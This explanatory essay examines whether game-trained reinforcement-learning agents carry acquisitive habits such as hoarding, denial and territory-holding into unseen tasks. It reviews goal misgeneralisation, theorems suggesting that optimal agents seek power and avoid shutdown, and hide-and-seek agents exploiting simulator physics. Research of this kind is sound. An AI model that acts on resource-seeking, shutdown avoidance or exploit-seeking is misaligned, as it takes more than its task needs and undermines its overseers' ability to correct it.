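# Whether game-trained agents carry acquisitive habits into unseen tasks

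## What an acquisitive habit is and how an unseen task can reveal one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Games are often used for training because they make practice easy and already have a score. Many also contain things worth having, and agents trained in them often learn to pick up objects, stockpile resources, keep things from rivals and occupy territory.

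These behaviours earn rewards in the game where the agent learned them. It is much less clear whether the agent continues them in tasks it never trained on, particularly where they earn nothing or lose points. Grabbing things is often just a sensible way to play a new task, so a test for habits needs fairly careful design.

### The terms, in one small game

In an invented game, an agent starts on one side of a small grid and a flag stands on the other, with a stream between them. Planks are scattered around the grid. The agent picks up a plank by walking over it, and can then use it to bridge the stream. Reaching the flag earns one point, the only reward in the game, and ends the round, which researchers call an episode.

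The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next move. In all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers over millions of moves. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual aim as the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. A point that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> points, where γ is a number slightly below one. With γ at 0.99, a flag reached in 15 steps is worth 0.86 points and a flag reached in 17 steps is worth 0.84. A two-step detour to fetch a useless plank therefore reduces the flag's value by only about 0.02 points.

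If every episode used the same grid, the network could memorise a sequence of moves. Designers prevent this with procedural generation, in which an algorithm lays out the stream, the flag and the planks afresh each time, so that the agent rarely meets the same map twice. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built sixteen procedurally generated games. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers then drew the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In a separate experiment, agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels before they scored as well on new levels as on old ones. An agent that collects planks on one memorised map may thus have learned only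 a route that happens to pass over planks. The collecting can reasonably be called a habit once it recurs on maps the agent has never seen.

A held-out task is one that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a zero-shot test as one in which the policy gets no further training on the held-out tasks and no data from them, although a policy with a memory may still adjust within a single episode. Fine-tuning means training the finished agent further on the new task. The zero-shot test is a cleaner way to study habits because it shows what the agent carried over from its original training, whereas fine-tuning changes the habits themselves. If an agent stops collecting planks after long practice on dry land, that shows how fast the tendency fades, and if it collects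 more, it may have learned to do so during the practice.

### Three kinds of grabbing

An acquisitive habit here means a learned tendency to take, keep or stockpile objects, to deny them to others, or to hold territory. The definition concerns only behaviour and does not assume that the agent wants planks or represents them as valuable. Such a habit is a disposition, which Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish from an ability. An ability is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, while a disposition is what it does when its abilities are intact. Every agent that has mastered the plank game can gather planks, so a habit shows only when an agent gathers them though nothing calls for it.

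Suppose an onlooker sees the agent pick up four planks on a new map. There are three quite different things this could be.

If the new task gives a point per plank, collecting planks is *rewarded grabbing*. If planks earn nothing but the agent needs them to cross four streams to the flag, collecting them is *useful grabbing*. Any competent agent would collect planks in either case, even one that had never needed them before. If the map has no streams and planks earn nothing, collecting the four planks is *surplus grabbing*. Only surplus grabbing is evidence that a habit has persisted after the conditions that produced it are gone.

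Telling surplus from useful grabbing is harder than the example suggests, and psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether a person's action is a habit. In a test called outcome devaluation, they train people to press a key for a snack, feed them that snack until it loses its appeal, and see whether they keep pressing. Those who do are counted as acting from habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome now meant a loss, and ran the test on 107 students. Pressing that looked habitual became much rarer, and it was more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions.

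The same mistake is easy to make with agents. If the policy sees only part of the map, a spare plank is a reasonable precaution against a stream around the corner, and counting it as surplus would be wrong. The objects in a test have to be worthless, and the agent needs some way of telling that they are. (Psychologists also use "habit" more narrowly, for a response that a cue triggers regardless of its result. A network that treats planks as a goal in their own right would fall outside that sense. It falls inside the behavioural one used here, because the surplus planks look the same either way.)

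### Neutral tasks, adverse tasks and what to count

Two kinds of held-out task can reveal a habit of taking more than the task requires. In a neutral task, the habit brings the agent no reward and almost no penalty. In an adverse task, it lowers the agent's score. Both are easy to make by removing the stream from the plank game.

| Version of the game | What a plank is good for | What a competent agent without the habit does | What plank-taking shows |
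|---|---|---|---|
| One point per plank | It is the reward | Takes all it can | Nothing about habits |
| One stream before the flag | Crossing | Takes one | Nothing, up to the first plank |
| No stream, planks beside the route (neutral) | Nothing; a step or two lost | Passes them, accidents aside | A habit, if it exceeds the accidental rate |
| No stream, planks in a far corner (adverse) | Nothing; many steps lost | Walks straight to the flag | A habit that persists at a price |

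In the adverse version, a 20-step detour lengthens the walk from 15 steps to 35 and cuts the value of the flag from 0.86 to about 0.70. Extra steps also reduced the agent's return during training, so the policy could have learned to avoid this loss. Making planks silently subtract a point would be a poor test, because a zero-shot agent can't know about the penalty before it picks one up.

High scores on held-out tasks, which are what most studies report, do not settle the matter. On a neutral task an agent that sweeps up every plank scores about as well as one that ignores them. On tasks that reward holding things, the habit may even raise the score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the general form of the problem. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, meaning something that went together with reward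 in training and that an agent may pursue in its place. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

arg max<sub>π</sub> *V*<sup>proxy</sup>(π; level) ⊆ arg max<sub>π</sub> *V*<sup>true</sup>(π; level)

Here *V* is the expected reward that policy π collects on the level. On a level of this kind, a perfect score is compatible with either goal. On a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the true goal. Adverse tasks are distinguishing levels for the habit, and if they are scarce in the test set, the average score will hide failures on them. For example, an agent that fails completely on one level in a hundred and plays the rest perfectly still averages 99%.

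A low score on an adverse task is not conclusive either, because the agent may just be lost. What the question requires is a direct count of how often the agent takes or holds things irrelevant to its goal, set against the same count for a competent agent that lacks the habit. Over *N* held-out maps, with *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the irrelevant objects the agent takes on map *i* and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> those the comparison agent takes, the surplus is

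(1/*N*) Σ (*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>).

For keeping and for holding ground, time spent can replace the number of objects.

The hard part is choosing the comparison agent, because any agent will pick up some planks that happen to lie in its path. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with a similar problem in a game about reaching a coin by working out how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. That rate gives a floor. An agent that moves at random gives a cruder one, though it also wanders over planks that a competent agent would never come near. Schulz and Scheuber ask for a stricter comparison with an identical copy of the machine that did not go through the history in question, run repeatedly under the same conditions. They add that an untreated copy shows only that the history as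 a whole made a difference. To attribute the effect to one feature of the history, the control has to go through everything else. In the plank game, that control would be an agent with the same network and the same amount of training on the same maps, but with bridges already in place, so that it learned to reach flags and never had a use for planks.

Researchers can also offer the agent a choice instead of measuring its score. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in procedurally generated mazes, then trained most of them to reach a different one. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes with each of 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first. Assigning each object a single number was enough to predict the more popular of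 two objects in about 90% of pairings left out of the fit. After the second stage, agents were still somewhat drawn to shapes and colours from the first, even where these had no part in the second goal. This is good evidence that a learned attraction can outlast its reward, but weaker evidence about acquisition, since an agent in these mazes can walk to an object but cannot carry it, store it or keep it from anyone. The second stage also contained no leftover objects from the first, so nothing in it trained the attraction away.

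### Goal misgeneralisation and plain incompetence

An agent can do badly on a new task because it is no longer competent, or because it competently pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, although it could observe its past rewards and would have scored better by standing still.

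Langosco and colleagues draw the distinction by calculating whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, or if it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it. On a small grid, using paths they had constructed, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a mostly aimless path. They note that the calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge competence by watching the agent. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, by which they mean that brief further training would be enough to make it do well there. A researcher can therefore fine-tune a copy of the agent to check that the skill is present, and keep the original for the zero-shot test.

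An agent can have an acquisitive habit, misgeneralise its goal, or do both. Langosco and colleagues found agents that kept collecting keys after they had enough to open every chest, though only chests brought reward, which is an example of both. The agent that followed a bad guide misgeneralised without acquiring anything. An agent that reaches every flag promptly while carrying as many planks as it can hold has a habit but has not misgeneralised, because both definitions of goal misgeneralisation require the agent to fail at the intended goal, so a search only for failures would miss the habit.

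### New maps, new opponents, new goals

A task can be unseen to different degrees. In the mildest case, the map is new but the goal is unchanged. The agent may instead meet a new opponent or partner (a "co-player"), or be given a new goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier game agents had coped with unfamiliar maps and opponents, but with the same goals in training and testing. The paper's environment, a family of 3D games called XLand, varies maps, co-players and goals.

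A new map usually leaves objects as useful as they were, so continued grabbing there is weak evidence of a habit. Some map changes do alter an object's usefulness, as when removing the stream makes every plank useless. Most environments that test generalisation nevertheless vary the starting situation, as a new map does. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting situation and 20 varied the reward, but none varied the reward alone.

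New co-players matter when testing for denial and territory, because withholding something makes sense only if another player could use it. If a second player who doesn't need planks joins the plank game and the agent still hides them, the agent seems to have a habit. But players in XLand can't see each other's goals, so hiding the planks early on could be ordinary caution. It would be stronger evidence of a habit if the agent kept hiding the planks after the other player had repeatedly walked past them.

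New goals give the clearest test, because the same object on the same map can be useful under one goal and useless under the next. They require a goal-conditioned policy, one that receives its current task as part of its input. Without that input, the agent could not detect the change, so continuing to collect the object would not be evidence of a habit. Goals in XLand are combinations of simple relations, including holding an object and not holding it, so a designer can turn a task that rewards grabbing into one that penalises it by adding "not". If the agent still picks up the object, the only other explanation left is that it never learned to interpret the "not". Tasks that negate another relation, such as being near an object or seeing a player, can check for that.

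## Why training on many tasks might create such habits or remove them

Picking things up helps in many games, so an agent trained on thousands of them will often be rewarded for it. One prediction is that the agent will form a general habit of picking things up and continue doing so in tasks where it has no use. The opposite prediction is that the agent will learn when to leave things alone, because some tasks penalize picking things up and the agent can observe which task it is playing. Most of the relevant mathematics concerns ideal agents that always choose the best action, and it supports the first prediction less directly than it seems to.

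### The argument from correlated rewards

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently it goes together with reward. Training on a wider range of tasks breaks up many accidental correlations. If reaching a flag earns reward, and the flag stands beside a tree in one game and beside a rock in the next, heading for trees no longer reliably earns reward. But many tasks require resources of some sort, so the correlation between acquiring them and earning reward may persist across varied tasks. They compare this with the human desire for social approval, which evolved because it went together with genetic fitness.

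The correlation between acquiring resources and reward need not be perfect. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a policy might learn the goal of acquiring resources along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where this doesn't bring reward. An exception learned for one kind of training task may not cover a new kind, and the agent would then go back to acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues also point out that goals that bring reward on many training tasks tend to be useful after training, for much the same reasons. Most of the acquisition that a learned habit produces would therefore be useful rather than surplus.

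This argument is about trained networks, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis about future systems far more capable than game agents. The paper supports it with a few small cases of misgeneralisation, such as the key-collecting agents, but does not test resource-gathering across many tasks. The argument also assumes that gathering resources helps in most training tasks, and that the network learns to gather them in general rather than only when it helps. The theorems on power-seeking bear mainly on the first assumption.

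### Why keeping options open pays under most goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix an environment, vary the reward function, and ask which actions an optimal policy takes under most of the variants. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Power, in their sense, is how well an agent could do from a state on average over a range of reward functions *R*:

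Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being there, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches one. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where it can stay or move permanently to one neighboring state has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

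The main theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, the action with more futures tends to be optimal. Here, "tends" means that for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour that action as favour the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man that ends with death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, two make the ghost best and four make a fruit best, so staying alive is optimal in twice as many cases as dying.

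Carrying a plank similarly lets the agent finish on either bank of the stream instead of only the near one, but an agent that can pick up a plank at any time loses very little by leaving it where it lies. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The theorem fits grabbing better when the choice is final, for instance because a rival will carry off any plank left behind.

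An optimal agent can also pass up power when reaching it takes longer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can take a short route that leaves two endings open or a longer one that leaves those two and a third. With random rewards, the longer route goes through the more powerful state (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only when the extra ending is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. The paper mentions stockpiling only in a conjecture that, for γ close to one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The paper also cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal.

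The theorem supports the idea that options are worth having under many different goals, so a designer who sets varied goals may well end up rewarding the agent for securing them. How often this happens in an actual game depends on the designer, who does not assign rewards at random. Even where the theorem applies, it does not predict that agents will take more than they need. For example, an optimal policy for reaching a flag on dry land does not collect planks that are out of the way.

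Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that whenever its settings lead it to one set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to another, larger set. If *n* rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. The settings can be the reward function that a designer gives to a training algorithm. Their main example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which has a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. Suppose the reward is a fixed positive amount for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. If a capable algorithm trains an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores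 too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so it is not retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

This brings the theory closer to trained agents, but it compares many training runs, each with its own reward, whereas a habit belongs to one agent across many tasks. Retargetability also doesn't distinguish an agent that gathers things because most goals call for it from one with a habit of gathering things whatever its goal, since both gather under most settings.

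### From a training reward to a learned goal

A trained network may not pursue its training reward in new situations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine what follows if the agent has learned some goal that fits its training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one available in each state it visited during training. In CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always have a coin at the far end, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set.

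The argument then assumes that the agent has learned a goal at all, modeled as a reward function, and that training picked this goal at random from the compatible set, with each member equally likely. Because the rewards of unvisited states never affected training, shuffling them still leaves a compatible goal.

Suppose the agent is in an unvisited state where one action shuts it down for good and the others lead to more unvisited states. It cannot return to familiar states, and no reward is negative. The learned goal gives 10 points for the shutdown state, which the agent can collect once, and 1 point for another place, to which it can keep returning. If those repeated visits are worth five visits after discounting, shutting down is worth 10 points and carrying on is worth 5. With the two rewards swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 50. So a goal that favours shutdown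 has a counterpart that favours carrying on, and with *n* such places it has *n* different counterparts. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% with nine places. As γ rises, repeated visits are worth more, so more places count towards *n*.

The paper proves a result about an agent that acts optimally for its learned goal. Despite its title, it does not measure a trained network. Krakovna and Kramar describe their assumptions as simplifications and call for work on how likely they are to hold. For habits, the main difficulty is the assumption of equal chances. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) depends only on the new situation, so an agent that learned to hoard planks and one that learned to avoid them would get the same prediction. A habit exists only if past reward makes some responses more likely in new places, and shuffling the rewards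 of unvisited states removes that influence. Real networks, however, respond to new states partly according to how much they resemble old ones.

### How well power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general account that does not require the agent's goal to be a sum of rewards over time. The agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Its utilities are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern except indifference to everything. A position gives more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. "Wider" can mean four things, which differ in how firmly they predict a choice between two positions, A and B.

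| The lotteries available from A | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Include all of B's and some others | Is more likely to choose A |
| Extend beyond B's in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Include a relabelled copy of B's and some others | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Extend beyond a relabelled copy of B's in every direction | Is more likely to choose A |

An all-purpose resource such as money comes closest to extending the agent's lotteries in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation, and a plank hardly qualifies. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then none of the four comparisons may apply. He proves that no ranking of all positions by power can settle these cases. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome and get an even chance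 of the other three, while a second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If an outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, an agent that likes all but one outcome expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that likes only one outcome expects 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

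The prediction is stronger for agents within reach of near-absolute power, which agents in games rarely are. Tarsney also notes that, as he defines power, one agent can gain it without another losing it, so his account alone does not predict that agents will deny objects to rivals. He does not claim that real agents' goals are random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting rearrangements reveals much about any particular agent. An agent acts on its own values, not shuffled versions of them, and the model of Turner and colleagues includes no learning or training environment that could show how likely the shuffled versions were. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. Someone who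 replies that a sensible agent would value all those states alike concedes that the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The same objection applies to planks. Ten planks can make over a thousand different inventories, but an agent that cares only about the flag has no use for that variety.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained networks to keep options open by rewarding agents for reaching states from which they could carry out many distinguishable skills. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to gather resources, make tools and build houses at night, when enemies appear. But the researchers defined the skills by their effects on the agent's inventory, so the objective rewarded gathering almost directly. The experiment shows that networks can learn to acquire things for the sake of options, but not that they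 learn this from a mixture of ordinary tasks or continue when the options are useless.

### Learning when to leave things alone

Training on many tasks could remove an acquisitive habit if the agent can observe its current goal. If a goal-conditioned policy, such as the one in XLand, trains on both "hold the plank" and "do not hold the plank", always grabbing the plank will lose reward on some tasks, and training will push the agent towards grabbing it only where that helps. Thorstad makes the broader claim that capable systems misgeneralise less as they meet a wider range of environments, much as people do. He contrasts simple agents that collect keys for their own sake with language models, any of which can explain why that would be a mistake. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a model could explain correctly what a task requires and still act out of habit.

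Training on varied tasks removes a habit only if some of those tasks penalize it. The number of such tasks needed depends on how heavily each one penalizes the habit. A toy model, which does not describe any experiment, illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose each task begins with a chance to grab something. In a share *p* of tasks, grabbing first gains *b* points. In the rest it costs *c* points, and declining is always worth nothing. A "blind" agent, which behaves the same way in every task, earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average if it always grabs. It therefore does best to grab when

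*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose grabbing gains *b* = 10 points in tasks where it helps and loses *c* = 5 points in the rest. An agent that grabs everywhere then gains points on average if grabbing helps in more than a third of tasks. If the share of tasks where it helps is *p* = 0.8, this agent averages 8 − 1 = 7 points per task, while an agent that grabs only where it helps averages 8. The one-point difference, (1 − *p*)*c*, is the entire incentive to learn when to grab.

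| Share of tasks where grabbing helps (*p*) | Cost elsewhere (*c*) | Best blind behaviour | Blind agent's average | Discriminating agent's average | Points forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | Grab | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | Grab | 7.98 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 5 | Grab | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Grab | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | Decline | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, *b* is 10. The incentive is strongest near the point where a blind agent would be indifferent, and it falls to zero as *c* approaches 0 or *p* approaches 1. In the last row, the blind agent makes the opposite mistake and leaves things alone even where they would help.

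Real training stops short of the best possible policy. If it can stop within ε points of the best average, blind grabbing can survive whenever (1 − *p*)*c* is no larger than ε. With *c* = 5 and ε = 0.5, that means adverse tasks make up at most a tenth of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar, general result for proxy goals, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the levels where pursuing the proxy lowers the return make up a share of training no larger than ε, then some policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy perfectly on the test levels and does badly there by the true goal. This shows only that training could end with such a policy. Policies that pursue the true goal also meet the same standard, and the theorem does not determine which policy a network will learn.

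Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where it falls furthest short of what it could have earned. In the toy model, the adversary would give a blind grabber only adverse tasks, raising the loss from the habit from 1 point to 5. They prove that a policy whose worst shortfall is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the same levels, provided it can observe which level it is on. Their experiments with networks trained in gridworlds broadly supported this, although the adversarial methods did not always remove the proxy.

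Under the toy model, acquisitive habits should survive where they lower the score only slightly or where training rarely punishes them. Many game habits lower the score only slightly. In the plank game, a two-step detour loses about 0.02 points, so if a fifth of the training maps have no stream, the habit loses an average of 0.004 points per episode. Adding neutral tasks does not discourage it. If grabbing helps in 80% of tasks, makes no difference in 19% and loses 5 points in the last 1%, an agent that learns when not to grab gains an average of only 0.05 points per task. Training discourages a habit only through the points it loses there, and the same behaviour may lose far more in a held-out task.

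The model leaves out how a network tells one task from another. An agent can't earn the forgone points if it can't observe its goal. Even if it can observe the goal, it may learn to tell tasks apart by a cue that works only in training. For example, it might learn to leave planks alone whenever its instructions contain "not", because every adverse training task used that word. On a new map where planks are useless because the stream is gone, instructions without that word would give it no reason to stop collecting them.

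## Hide-and-seek agents retrained on five new tasks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI describe training agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned to drag these objects, lock them in place and keep them from the other team. The researchers then retrained the agents on five tasks outside the game and compared their progress with that of agents with different prior training. Few game agents have taken and withheld objects so conspicuously, so the five tasks seem a good place to look for acquisitive habits that persist after they stop being useful.

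### How hiders came to lock everything

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. For each episode, an algorithm lays out new walls and rooms and scatters three to nine boxes and two ramps among them. An agent can drag an object just in front of it or lock the object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. In its summary of the work, OpenAI stresses that agents have no direct incentive to touch objects or explore.

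Objects mattered anyway, because they affected who could see whom. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them to make shelters. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to a shelter and climb over the wall. Only about 10 million episodes after that, the hiders had learned to stop them by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there.

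At around 380 million episodes, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had expected the contest to end before this. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when off the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, that the first version of the arena had no boundary, and some early hiders would grab a wall and run away with it forever, using it as a screen. After the researchers enclosed the arena, hiders found that they could force a ramp through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

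Ramp locking is a clear case of denial. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) points out that the ramps are not obviously useful to the hiders, who have reason to lock them only because seekers can use them. He treats the game as an example of how controlling resources can serve a goal that doesn't mention them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, arguing that since the agents learned to use tools as a means to an end, more intelligent agents might come to seek power and resources in the same way.

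The hide-and-seek game supports Carlsmith's point well, but it is weak evidence for a general habit of seizing objects, because seizing them was useful in the game. The hiders started locking every box only after the seekers had learned to ride them, which looks more like a response to a threat than a growing tendency to acquire boxes. The threat never went away, so observers could not see whether the hiders would have kept locking boxes without it.

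Still, one feature of the training should favour a habit of locking boxes. Nobody earns or loses points during the preparation phase, so a hider that locks one box too many loses only time, which matters only if it needed that time for something else. Training would therefore have done little to teach the network when to leave a box alone.

### The five tasks

Baker and colleagues proposed the new tasks as intelligence tests to find out what the agents had learned, since reward is a poor guide to progress when both teams keep improving. An agent does each task alone. Two tasks test manipulation. The other three test memory and the ability to keep track of objects, though two of those also involve locking boxes.

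In *object counting*, the agent is fixed to one spot and watches six boxes slide left or right until they disappear behind a wall. It then has to predict how many went each way. The researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier that read the network's memory.

In *lock and return*, the agent searches six connected rooms for a single box, locks it and goes back to where it started. It earns reward for locking the box and loses reward for unlocking it. *Sequential lock* has four boxes spread over three rooms without doors, so the agent must use ramps to get over the walls. The boxes lock only in a certain order, which the agent has to discover by trial and error.

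In *construction from a blueprint*, the agent drags boxes onto marked sites on an open floor, with one to four sites and up to eight boxes. In *shelter construction*, the agent must use three long boxes and five cubes to enclose a stationary cylinder. The reward depends on how many straight lines from the surrounding walls to the cylinder remain unblocked.

OpenAI compared the hide-and-seek agent with two others. The "fresh" agent started from random parameters. The "exploration" agent had trained with a bonus for reaching states it had rarely visited. That training also taught it to handle objects, though OpenAI describes it as moving them around "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

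The researchers ran each comparison with three random seeds (six for the blueprint task, where results varied more) and plotted learning curves. They describe the differences only as slight.

| Task | What earns reward | Does it pay to move or lock objects? | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Correct predictions | No; the agent cannot act | Slightly worse than the exploration agent |
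| Lock and return | Locking a box, then returning | Yes, locking | Slightly better than both rivals |
| Sequential lock | Locking four boxes in order | Yes, locking, with ramps as a means | Slightly better than both rivals |
| Construction from a blueprint | Boxes on or near marked sites | Yes, moving | Slightly better than both rivals |
| Shelter construction | Boxes that screen the cylinder | Yes, moving | Same final reward as the fresh agent, reached slightly more slowly |

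Four of the five tasks therefore reward behaviour that a former hider might carry over, and the fifth gives the agent no way to show it. None tests whether the agent would still behave that way when doing so was useless or harmful. An agent that grabbed and locked objects out of habit would often have done well on these tasks, and so would one that had only learned how to grab and lock them.

The blueprint task comes closest to testing whether agents grab more boxes than they need. When there are eight boxes and two sites, six boxes are spare, and a researcher could count how often each agent drags a spare box after filling the sites. Baker and colleagues did not report such a count.

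### Features, skills and a slow start on shelters

Shelter construction gave the oddest result. Of the five tasks, it most closely resembles what the hiders had done for hundreds of millions of episodes, yet it is the only one the hide-and-seek agent learned more slowly than an agent with no prior training.

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning roughly that the network had not stored the ability to place a box separately from the circumstances in which it had learned to do so. They distinguish skills from features, which are the network's internal summaries of what it observes, such as where a wall is or which boxes the agent has already visited. They conjecture that the hide-and-seek agent's gains came from reusing features, and that doing better on the other two tasks would have required reusing skills, which is much harder.

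The researchers also retrained copies of the agent from each stage of the hide-and-seek contest on the new tasks. Copies from later stages did better on the navigation and spatial memory tasks. On the manipulation tasks, how far a copy had progressed in hide-and-seek made no consistent difference. This also counts somewhat against a habit of handling boxes that carries over to new tasks, because the later copies came from agents that had learned to lock ramps and then every box.

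Agents also seem to learn useful features from other hiding games. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) describes agents that learned to encode whether one thing contains another and whether a hidden object still exists by playing an object-hiding game. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), the hiders' features depended on their handicaps, and a hider that was too strong had no need to learn useful ones. Both studies examined what the networks represent, so they don't show what the agents would do with a box they had no use for.

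The second half of the explanation is weaker. Dragging a box onto a marked site seems to need manipulation skill as much as building a shelter does, yet the hide-and-seek agent came out slightly ahead on the blueprint task. Features could account for that gain, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of manipulation skill. With only six runs per agent on the blueprint task, three on the shelter task and small gaps between the curves, some of the pattern may also be due to chance.

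The agents may also have started slowly because their old behaviour interfered with the new task. Hiders built shelters around themselves, often using existing walls, whereas the new task put a cylinder in an open room. An agent inclined to wall itself in would have had to unlearn that habit. This is a reasonable guess, and the slow start is the only result that might reflect an acquisitive habit. But a network can also start slowly because its features suit the new task badly, and the learning curve would look the same.

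### The missing first episode

Fine-tuning can erase a habit, so a test for one should examine the agent's behaviour before retraining begins. In a hypothetical arena with eight boxes and no opponent, a former hider might lock six boxes before doing anything else, while a fresh agent locks one by accident. Once both had learned to lock only what the task requires, that difference of five boxes would be gone, and the former hider's score could have risen quickly or slowly during retraining.

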